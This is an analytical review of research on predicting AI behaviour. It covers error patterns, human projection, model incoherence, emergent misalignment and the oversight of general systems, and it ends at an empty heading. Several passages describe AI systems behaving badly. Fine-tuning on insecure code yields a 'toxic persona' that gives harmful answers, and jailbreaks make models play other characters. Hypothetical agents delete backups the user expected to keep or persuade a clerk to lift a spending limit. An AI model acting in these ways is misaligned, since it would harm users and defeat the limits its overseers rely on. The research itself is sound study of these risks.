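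However, the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty, even the lowest. None of the LLaMA models got even 60% right at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues use the term "difficulty concordance" for how closely a model's errors match what people find difficult. They measured it with the 2021 generality metric based on spread, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Models trained further to follow instructions were right more often than raw models but had lower concordance. Someone using a raw model for sums soon learnt that it couldn't add. Its further-trained successor might add two fifty-digit numbers correctly and then fail on 3913 + 92, which nobody who had seen the first result would think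 to check.

### Wrong answers replaced refusals

A model can also fail by not answering. Zhou and colleagues classed refusals, evasions and text that was not an answer as "avoidant", and counted them separately from wrong answers. The distinction matters because a user who gets no answer knows they still need one.

Avoidance fell sharply as models became larger and better at following instructions, and it almost vanished in GPT-4. Wrong answers that looked plausible replaced much of it. The researchers calculated what share of each model's failures were wrong answers rather than avoidant ones. If an early model gives 60 correct, 30 avoidant and 10 wrong answers, and a later one gives 75, 1 and 24, that share rises from 25% to 96% even though the later model is more accurate. Users also face more than twice as many wrong answers.

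The early models deserve little credit for avoiding questions, since they often did so only by producing irrelevant text. Later models were more likely to say that they didn't know, which is an improvement. But a cautious system should decline more often as questions get harder, and this rarely happened. Where avoidance did rise with difficulty, the correlation was weak or the rise soon stopped.

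One likely cause is how developers trained the models. Human raters tend to mark down hedging, and at least one developer set out to build a model that was never evasive. Most of the tests that developers compete on give no credit for declining to answer. Different training could change this, and Zhou and colleagues recommend training models to avoid answering when they should, rather than as rarely as possible.

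### The same question in different words

Changing the wording of a question could also change whether a model got it right. Suppose two models are each tested on 15 phrasings of every question, and each is right 80% of the time. The first gets every question right in 12 of the 15 phrasings. The second gets 80% of the questions right in all 15 phrasings and the other 20% wrong in all 15. A user can learn which questions the second model fails. The first model fails some phrasings of every question, so a user can't learn which questions to avoid, and a correct answer to one phrasing is poor evidence that the model will answer another correctly.

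Zhou and colleagues defined prompt stability as

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,P(\text{right again} \mid \text{right}) + P(\text{wrong again} \mid \text{wrong})\,\big]$$

where "again" means after drawing another phrasing of the same question. For the first model this is ½(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5, the lowest possible value, and for the second it is 1.

Models trained to follow instructions were more stable across different wordings, though each still had areas where wording mattered. Some wordings worked better than average on hard questions and worse on easy ones. A user who finds a wording that solves a hard question will naturally keep using it, and may then get more wrong answers to easy ones.

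### Do people catch the errors?

If people could spot wrong answers, it would matter less that they can't foresee them. In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people can spot them. Participants saw questions with models' answers and judged each answer correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said they were unsure; the dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct.

Participants made this mistake often enough that only easy sums and a wider range of anagrams counted as safe. Both are simple to check. For an anagram, anyone can confirm that the word uses the right letters. The other benchmarks had few or no areas where people caught most errors, even among easy questions. Participants recognized that some questions were hard, and models got more of those wrong, but participants did not reject answers to them any more often.

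Checking can be worthwhile even if it misses some errors. In the invented case, the strong model's 70 errors turn a gain of 430 into a loss of 200. Users would break even by catching 23 of the 70, if checking took no effort and they rejected no correct answers. They could probably catch that many with anagrams, but might not with questions about cities they had never heard of.

People interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) were more optimistic. Most said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, particularly on subjects they knew. One looked for strange wording, a method that should work less well as models write more fluently. Participants may also have overestimated their ability, because they wouldn't know about the errors they missed. But the interviews suggest a limit to the checking study. Its participants were mostly not experts, and a chemist would surely catch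 more errors in chemistry than they did.

### Carrying human difficulty over to AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tried to find out what people base their predictions on. They suspected that people assume AI finds hard whatever humans find hard, and call this human projection. In their model, the difficulty people assign to a task for an AI system is

$$\tilde{\delta}^A = \lambda\, \delta^H + (1-\lambda)\, \delta^A$$

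where δᴴ is its difficulty for humans, δᴬ is its true difficulty for the system, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of projection.

Researchers used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and defined difficulty as the share of adults who got a question wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly. Its errors were unrelated to how hard adults found the questions, and it got about a fifth wrong at every difficulty level.

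The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it, on average, about a 90% chance of being right on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. Their mean estimate of 80% was close to its actual score, but they were wrong about which questions it would get wrong. Someone who ignored the questions and said 82% every time would have predicted better.

Projection also affects what people learn from a single result. Suppose a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one solves 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and a weak one solves 70% and 20%. By Bayes' rule, one result changes the chance that the system is strong as follows:

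| Result | Chance that the system is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves a hard question | 75% |
| Solves an easy question | 56% |
| Fails a hard question | 33% |
| Fails an easy question | 25% |

An easy failure therefore counts most against a system, and a hard success counts most in its favour. (As printed, the paper's formula for failures implies the opposite, apparently because an inequality sign is reversed.) Participants reasoned this way about ChatGPT: seeing it solve one of the hardest questions raised their estimates by roughly 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest, and an easy failure lowered them by about 5 points more than a hard one. This is good reasoning about a person taking the test, but ChatGPT's easy and hard failures were equally uninformative because its success rate was the same at every level of difficulty.

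These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that human difficulty did predict errors, and whose tests included a version of GPT-3.5. The range of questions probably explains much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues included hundred-digit sums and graduate-level physics, which are far harder for a model than school mathematics with four or five options to choose from. If so, projection is a reasonable first guess when questions vary widely in difficulty, but a poor one when they vary little and a model's errors have other causes.

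A field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, found similar reactions when what varied was how understandable the chatbot's mistakes were. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents real answers that were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% further after the stranger errors. When offered a link to the chatbot or to some articles, 39% of those who saw the stranger errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in actual use is much less certain. Dewey was usually right, and Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that participants gave up on a good system because its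 rare mistakes were unlike those a person would make.

### When people see a whole record

A more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found that errors on easy tasks did not reduce people's reliance on an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks. The 577 participants saw ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a prize of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

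More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. But people who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid almost as much ($0.23) as those who had seen errors on hard ones ($0.25). The difference was not significant, and Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger one. On a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, errors on easy diagrams lowered expectations slightly more than errors on hard ones.

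The two experiments may be compatible. Participants who judged ChatGPT saw a single result, whereas those who saw the diagram tool fail at easy tasks also saw it succeed at all the hard ones, which should have impressed them. In the example above, a system that fails an easy question and solves a hard one has a 50% chance of being strong, compared with 39% for one that solves the easy question and fails the hard one. In the Rasch model, a standard way of scoring exams, only the number of correct answers matters. People who assumed that tasks that are hard for humans would also be hard for the tool could therefore have bid as these participants did.

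Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that people mind unfamiliar patterns less if the patterns are clear. For example, people don't distrust calculators for being unable to hold a conversation. The experiment put all the errors at one end of the scale and showed the tasks in order, which made the pattern easy to notice. The researchers also planted the errors, so the results are about how people react, not how reliable any current model is. Bids are also an imperfect measure of prediction, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do so.

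### Other assumptions from human life

People seem to expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own. They also expected an agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. The general factor in benchmark scores supports this belief when people compare models, but it hardly helps them predict what a particular model will get wrong.

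The same tendency affects predictions about choices that have no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. For example, if most people would share 40 of 100 coins and the model would share 80, the average guess would be below 60. Users who assume that the model has ordinary human preferences may therefore tell it too little about their own.

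### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The main results about delegation and difficulty come from long-superseded models. Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 of 2023 did not reason at length before answering, and Zhou and colleagues excluded systems that hand work to outside tools, such as a calculator. Longer reasoning and outside tools are both obvious ways to reduce careless errors on easy sums. A limited search found no repeat of Vafa and colleagues' survey with models from 2025 or 2026. The survey's figures and the error rates on easy questions may therefore not describe today's systems.

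The closest recent evidence is *SciPredict* (2026), which asked models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Models were more often right on questions that people rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' own ratings of confidence, difficulty and feasibility did not predict their accuracy well. The result for human ratings supports the finding that difficulty predicts errors on average, but it doesn't show whether models can now be relied on to answer easy questions correctly, or how well people would choose which questions to give to a model.

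The way people form expectations of AI may change more slowly than the models do, because people project from their experience with other people. But experience with AI could change it too. Most participants in these studies had used chatbots for about a year at most, so Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey over time.

### Can people learn to predict better?

Practice is the obvious remedy, and Dreyfuss and Raux gave people a fair amount of it. Participants made sixty decisions about whether to give a mathematics question to a human or to an AI system, and learnt after each whether their choice had succeeded. There were two colour-coded groups of questions:

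| Questions | Human success rate | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more questions of each colour. The best choice was to give the blue ones to people and the green ones to the AI system, which would yield about 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI system would yield 13.2, and giving everything to people 10.1.

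After sixty rounds, only 55% of those who had worked with a chatty, named AI made the best choice, and 34% gave it every question. Participants saw only the results of the option they picked, so anyone who stopped giving blue questions to humans stopped learning how well humans did on them. People probably learn even more slowly outside the laboratory, where tasks aren't colour-coded and many errors go unnoticed. Gans's model of uneven capabilities implies this too.

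The way the experimenters described the AI system made a noticeable difference. A second group had the same practice with the same answers, but was told that the system was a "black box", with no name or human touches. In that group, 73% made the best choice and 15% gave the system everything. These participants knew no more about the system's errors than the first group did, but they had less reason to expect it to make the same errors as a person. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use, because each group had fewer than sixty people and the success rates were chosen to tempt people into relying on AI too much. Still, the result suggests a problem for companies that give chatbots names and personalities to make them easier to understand.

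A model could also give a confidence estimate with each answer. This would help only if the estimates were higher for correct answers, and the evidence is discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the more capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at predicting which tasks they would solve. The models did no extended reasoning in this test. According to the news site The Decoder, another study found that even GPT-5 was barely better than chance at predicting which tasks it would fail.

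A user can correct for a model's overconfidence if they know, for example, that it succeeds 80% of the time when its estimate is 95%, and 50% of the time when its estimate is 80%. But if its estimate is 95% for every task, the user can't use it to tell which tasks the model is more likely to fail. These studies measured the models' estimates, but no one has yet tested whether seeing such estimates would help people delegate better.

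Warnings depend on the same ability. A notice that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it may make users more cautious without helping them identify which answers to doubt. In the invented case, suppose the strong model declines 100 of its 500 questions. If it declines at random, users get about 344 right answers and 56 wrong ones, for a net loss of 160. If 50 of the questions it declines are ones it would have got wrong, users get 380 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for a net gain of 200.

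The warning can also come from outside the model. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a separate AI supervisor in medicine and other critical areas, and Vafa and colleagues suggest interfaces that show users where a model performs well. Assessors trained on demand ratings can already forecast a model's performance on single questions. Researchers could test whether those forecasts help by giving them to half of a group of users, letting everyone choose what to delegate, and comparing how many serious errors each half fails to catch.

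## Does greater capability make a general system's conduct harder to predict?

A company that asks an AI agent to reduce its data storage bill may be right to expect a lower bill next month without knowing whether the agent will compress old files, move them to a cheaper supplier or delete the backups. All three would lower the bill, but anyone who oversees the agent also needs to know what it will do.

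### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) traces the problem of predicting a more intelligent system to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who said that writers face it whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own. Writers can't easily describe a plan cleverer than any they could devise.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the point in blog posts in October 2008, using chess. A spectator who could always predict Garry Kasparov's next move could play as well as Kasparov by making the same moves at another board. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of Kasparov's moves, but can predict that he will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, because in both cases he would pick the best move he could find. His belief that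 Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of the result.

Predicting every move in a game can be much harder than predicting who will win. If a spectator guesses each move correctly 40% of the time, and the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing forty in a row is about one in eight quadrillion, yet the same spectator could reasonably be 95% sure who will win.

Uncertainty about an expert also differs from uncertainty about a random process. Yudkowsky imagined a chess computer that picks each move at random, weighted by his own estimates of how likely Kasparov would be to play it. He would be as unsure of the computer's next move as of Kasparov's, but he would expect the computer to play worse because it would sometimes pick a blunder.

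His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't say which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. His confidence depends on believing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

A reader replied that there is nothing strange about this. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, but nobody can say when it will switch the heating on without knowing the weather and how many guests will come. A system doesn't need great intelligence to produce predictable results through unpredictable actions. It only needs to keep correcting towards a target, and its actions have to vary with circumstances to keep the result the same. A heater on a fixed timetable acts predictably, but the room's temperature then depends on the weather.

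Greater capability can make actions easier to predict. A beginner may overlook a checkmate in one move, but an expert will almost certainly play it. An expert's actions are hard to predict mainly when the observer can't work out the best one, or when several are about equally good.

### When the goal is uncertain

The rules of chess settle what counts as winning. When a system's goal is in doubt, capability does much less to make the result predictable. Suppose the passenger is only 90% sure that the friend is heading for the airport. A weak driver reaches the intended destination 70% of the time and a strong one 99% of the time:

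| Outcome | Weak driver | Strong driver |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the airport | 63% | 89% |
| Tries to reach the airport and fails | 27% | 1% |
| Was heading somewhere else | 10% | 10% |

Better driving makes arrival more likely, but it cannot raise the forecast above 90%. It also makes a wrong destination the usual reason for missing the flight, accounting for about 92% of missed flights with the strong driver, compared with about 27% with the weak one.

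People who instruct an AI agent are often in the passenger's position, because they seldom state everything they want. The company with the storage bill took it for granted that its backups would survive. Yampolskiy points out that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and most have unwanted side effects. Someone can correctly predict that an agent will reach its stated goal without knowing what else it will change along the way.

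Some prediction is possible even if a system's goal is completely unknown. Arbital, a reference site that Yampolskiy quotes, gives the example of an alien machine full of superconducting cables. An engineer who didn't know what the power was for could still infer that the machine carries electrical power efficiently. This works because many different goals call for the same means, an idea called instrumental convergence. But such predictions are very general and don't tell us which specific actions a system will take.

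The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested treating the builders' values as evidence of what a system will try to achieve, because the builders can influence the system's values. This method depends on training producing the values the builders intended.

### Does superior intelligence rule out prediction?

Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim than Yudkowsky. He says nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if its goals are known. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which is impossible because the system is by definition smarter than any person.

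The argument shows that no unaided person can predict every decision such a system makes. This is a modest conclusion, since one surprise in a million decisions would make it true. The proof gives no reason to expect surprises to be common, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions better than chance.

The inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system also fails when people have tools. Yampolskiy says the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know what move it would make. But the developers of a deterministic chess program could run a second copy on a faster machine and see each move in advance, even if they played chess badly. Yampolskiy could answer that the copy is doing the predicting. His proof would then stand, but the copy's warning would be just as useful to an overseer. A more practical limitation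 is that the copy needs the same inputs as the original, and a company can't know what emails its customers will send next week.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever produce a particular output. This doesn't rule out proving something about one program, or writing programs that are easy to analyse.

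He also suggests a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This seems doubtful, because a program that moves at random is terrible at chess, yet its moves are as hard to guess as any. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Arbital's contributors make the related point that an AI could be less competent than a person overall and still surprise people, because it searches among options they have difficulty handling.

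People can often rule out a harmful result without predicting specific actions, even if Yampolskiy is right that completely safe AI will always be impossible. If an agent can spend only from an account that contains £500, its owner doesn't need to predict any purchases to know the most that account can lose.

This assurance depends on how well people understand the ways around the limit. Yampolskiy's sources argue that chemistry is understood well enough for us to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. But they say we should expect a very capable agent to find methods of persuasion that nobody anticipated, because human psychology is complicated and has surprised people many times. The £500 limit therefore holds only if the system can't persuade the clerk who has the authority to raise it.

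### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Developers of language models were also surprised by which capabilities their systems had. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), written when GPT-3 was a leading model, describes a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. Loss is a model's average error at predicting text, and it falls smoothly as models grow. The paper argues that this regularity encouraged rapid development, because companies knew a larger model would be better on average, but that the unpredictable details made it hard to anticipate what would happen after release.

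A model's overall loss can be predictable even when its specific abilities are not, because the loss is averaged over so much text. If one word in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, a model could go from failing every sum to solving them all with hardly any change in its overall loss.

Researchers have since disputed how sudden such jumps really are. On one view, they often come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number, its errors on different digits are independent, and a test gives credit only if the whole number is right:

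| Digits correct | Whole numbers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on single digits rises steadily down the table, but the test score, which requires the whole number to be right, stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A developer would need to measure accuracy on single digits to see the improvement coming.

This arithmetic shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that every jump has this cause. To show that a particular jump does, someone would have to find a score with partial credit that rose smoothly beforehand. If they find that score only after the jump, it explains the surprise but did not prevent it. And for a customer who needs the entire number to be correct, the model still goes from useless to useful over a short period, whichever metric the developer prefers. Better metrics can therefore help predict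 abilities that developers already test for, but not those that nobody has thought to measure.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A model that has an ability may still use it differently from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether more capable systems will fail systematically, as if pursuing a wrong goal, or inconsistently, in ways that serve no goal.

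The title comes from a 2023 theory by study co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent things behave less coherently. His evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey recorded only people's impressions, so the 2026 study was designed to measure models' conduct directly.

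The researchers gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. If the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A, a model that always chooses B has bias but no variance. Another model chooses A in 60% of runs, B in 20% and C in 20%. Measured with squared differences, its error is 0.8, with 0.24 from bias and 0.56 from variance. The study calls variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 70% in this case.

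A forecaster who has seen enough of the model that always chooses B can predict its next mistake exactly, but even with a complete record of the other model, they can predict only that about four runs in ten will go wrong.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. They also tried to fix real software, and were scored on whether the new code passed a set of tests. Finally, they were asked questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

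Inconsistency made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably less consistent. This comparison controls for difficulty, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A short argument may be able to make only one answer to a question plausible, while a long argument could make several plausible. The pattern would then come from the question rather than the model.

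Allowing more reasoning in a model's settings slightly reduced inconsistency for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more, since the average of ten independent answers has a tenth of the variance of a single answer. But averaging doesn't work for actions such as deleting a file.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, describes similar inconsistency in Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. Several profitable runs in a row would therefore have given little warning that the next would fail. The breakdowns also showed no clear connection with how full the model's working memory was.

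### Do larger models behave less consistently?

The results for model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models, the share of error due to inconsistency fell with size on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks were more accurate, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so inconsistency made up a larger share of their remaining error.

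A rising share does not mean that a model has become less consistent. Imagine two models that take the same ten questions many times:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 6 | 9 |
| Error rate on those it usually gets right | 10% | 5% |
| Inconsistent errors per ten questions | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Inconsistent share of all errors | 13% | 31% |

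The larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but the share of its errors that are inconsistent is more than double the smaller model's, because systematic errors fell proportionally more. The larger model is also easier to predict. A forecaster who knew the success rate on each question would have a lower average Brier score for the larger model (0.043) than for the smaller one (0.054).

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post written soon after the study, makes this objection with extreme examples. A model with almost no error would count as highly incoherent if most of its remaining error was variance, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the small networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they couldn't do the task, so their bias is no evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal. It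 also criticises the study for emphasising the cases where larger models were less consistent, when consistency stayed the same or improved in most experiments.

A respondent for the study accepted some of this criticism, including that parts of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the study measured. In a later version of their online summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and inconsistency as "inconsistent" and call the result for long tasks their most robust finding.

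*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) found a more technical fault in the study's main formula. The formula uses a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. When each run produces a single choice, this average puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the formula treats every error on the question as inconsistent, whether the model is wrong in 3% of runs or 40%. Larger models get more questions right in most runs, so more of their errors are treated this way. By the original measure, the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less consistent than the smallest. On four alternative measures, inconsistency fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

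The claim that larger models are less consistent is therefore weak. The finding about long tasks is stronger, partly because the software test used an ordinary average, which doesn't have this fault.

The study is also limited in what it can show about wrong goals. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers and believed that training had not rewarded the models for anything much different from correct answers. They acknowledge that if training did reward the wrong thing, systematic error could come to dominate as models became more capable.

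### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change a model's conduct in ways its developers did not intend. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learnt to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

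Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole explanation. The educational version differed in what the code implied about whoever wrote it. A programmer who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is probably dishonest, but showing the same code to a class doesn't suggest that a teacher is.

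*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found evidence for such a mechanism inside GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. Strengthening one of these features pushed the original model towards misalignment more effectively than strengthening any other. In the training text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to get round a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a different character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

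On this account, the model had already learnt to represent such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened one of them, which then affected answers on every subject. This fits the idea that a chatbot is a character a model has learnt to play.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mechanism in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought their rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents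 for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed the conduct. The 62% is the highest rate they reached, not an estimate of how often ordinary fine-tuning causes harm.

### From surprise to explanation

Emergent misalignment gives some support to the view that general systems are harder to predict. In a collection of ten thousand separate office programs, retraining the one that handles invoices can't affect the one that handles receipts. A language model uses much of the same internal machinery for different tasks, so a developer who changes how it writes code may also change how it talks to a lonely teenager, and checking the code it writes would not reveal the problem.

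These side effects can become predictable once researchers understand them, because a few shared features influence conduct across many subjects. Developers can monitor and adjust those features instead of having to find and correct a separate cause of harm on each subject.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this more hopeful reading. Misalignment after fine-tuning was broad, but it affected some questions much more than others. This variation was partly predictable from the model's internal activity when it read each question before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training questions and the unrelated test questions, as one would expect if a shared structure linked them.

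A side effect can be predictable and still be hard to prevent. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the side effects by changing the training schedule, but they found no strong case in which a model learnt the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

Even a good account of the mechanism may predict only tendencies. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when researchers sample their answers again. A developer might correctly predict that a model will give harmful answers to a certain type of question 30% of the time and still not know whether its next answer will be harmful.

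The most useful test would be to forecast the effects of new training data. Researchers could examine a model and a proposed set of examples, predict which unrelated questions the training will affect and by how much, and only then train the model. Success on data quite unlike insecure code would show that they understood the side effects well enough to anticipate them. Developers could also use such forecasts to reject a harmful dataset before training on it.

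## Are general systems harder to oversee than narrow ones?

Overseeing a narrow program mostly means checking whether it does its one job properly. The overseer of a general system also has to find out what people are using it for, decide what counts as a good result in each case, and look out for things it does that nobody requested. These duties make general systems harder to oversee, but part of the difficulty comes from the separate choice to let them act unsupervised. General systems also have some advantages over narrow ones.

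### Why generality makes oversight harder

Engineers normally test software against a specification, a statement of what it should do. A program that reads postcodes from envelopes should output the postcode on the envelope, and anyone can check whether it did. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that general-purpose systems have no such specification, because no single task or set of inputs defines what they are for. A rude reply to a customer's complaint about a late parcel is a fault, but the same reply may be right if a novelist has asked for dialogue.

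Testing also gives weaker statistical guarantees for general systems. If a program correctly reads 3,000 envelopes drawn at random from the post, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. (The limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.) This calculation assumes that the test envelopes come from the same population as those the program will read later. Nobody can draw a random sample of next year's requests to a chatbot, because users keep thinking of new ones. If a developer tests every kind of request it can imagine, and these make up 98% of what people ask, a chatbot that receives a million requests a day will still get 20,000 a day of kinds that nobody has tested.

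General systems can also act in ways the task doesn't call for. The postcode reader can output only a postcode, but an agent asked to tidy a spreadsheet may also be able to send email, search the internet and write programs, because it needs those tools for other tasks. Its overseer has to check the spreadsheet and everything else the agent could have touched.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) separates three things that might be unpredictable about an AI system: its scope (the areas it works in), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results. A chess program's moves may surprise everyone, but it will only play chess. With general-purpose AI, all three can be unpredictable. Aguirre attributes this to training, because a model that learns to predict text about every kind of work has to pick up some ability at each.

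He also says that "narrow" more or less means having predictable scope and behaviour. If so, narrow systems keep to their scope by definition, and only their results are left to investigate.

### Narrow systems can still fail unpredictably

Aguirre describes AlphaGo as "very controllable". However, human players could beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting their weaknesses. An overseer who had watched such a program defeat champions would have had no reason to expect this, so narrowness did not make success predictable. Narrowness did limit the damage, because a Go program that fails in an unusual position only loses the game.

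A narrow system's limits are less reassuring when its job is dangerous. Aguirre gives the example of driving, which is nominally one task. Fairly small AI systems can drive tolerably well, but driving reliably enough to be safe takes a lot of knowledge about the world. A car that recognises only road users and road signs may not respond correctly to a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. More general knowledge would probably make its failures rarer and easier to foresee.

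### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed a way to have breadth without a single general agent. Developers would build many AI services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". One service would develop new services. A customer with an unfamiliar task would get a new service built for it, so the collection could keep extending its range even if no part of it could do much alone.

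Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services", and wrote in a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. The ten thousand office programs behind a single text box would be an early version, except that human engineers have to build each new program.

The arrangement would help an overseer even if nobody could understand the inner workings of any service. Developers would know how they had built each one, how much computing power it had, which other services it could communicate with and whether it could change. Drexler also separates learning from use. Developers would use experience from many copies of a service to build the next version, while the copies in use stayed the same. The clinic that tested its assistant in January could therefore rely on the results in June.

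He was willing to give services broad knowledge because he thought their tasks could still be bounded. A translation service, for example, may need to know a great deal about medicine to translate a medical leaflet, but its job ends when it has produced the translation. He also thought that training a system hard for one task tends to focus it on that task.

The last claim may not hold when developers start from a general model. In research on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning models on the narrow task of writing insecure code also changed how they answered questions on unrelated subjects. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to make an "invoice service" should therefore not assume that the result is a narrow system.

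Drexler also argued that general agents would offer no compelling value, since services could do the same work. He seems to have underestimated the demand for such agents. By 2025, as Aguirre notes, AI companies were turning towards autonomous agents that could do expert work in many fields. The owner of a small shop, for example, may want to hand over online orders completely, but with a catalogue of services, the owner would still have to decide which one to use and when.

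Drexler warned that services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and he did not claim that services would be safe in themselves. He also left open under what conditions a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

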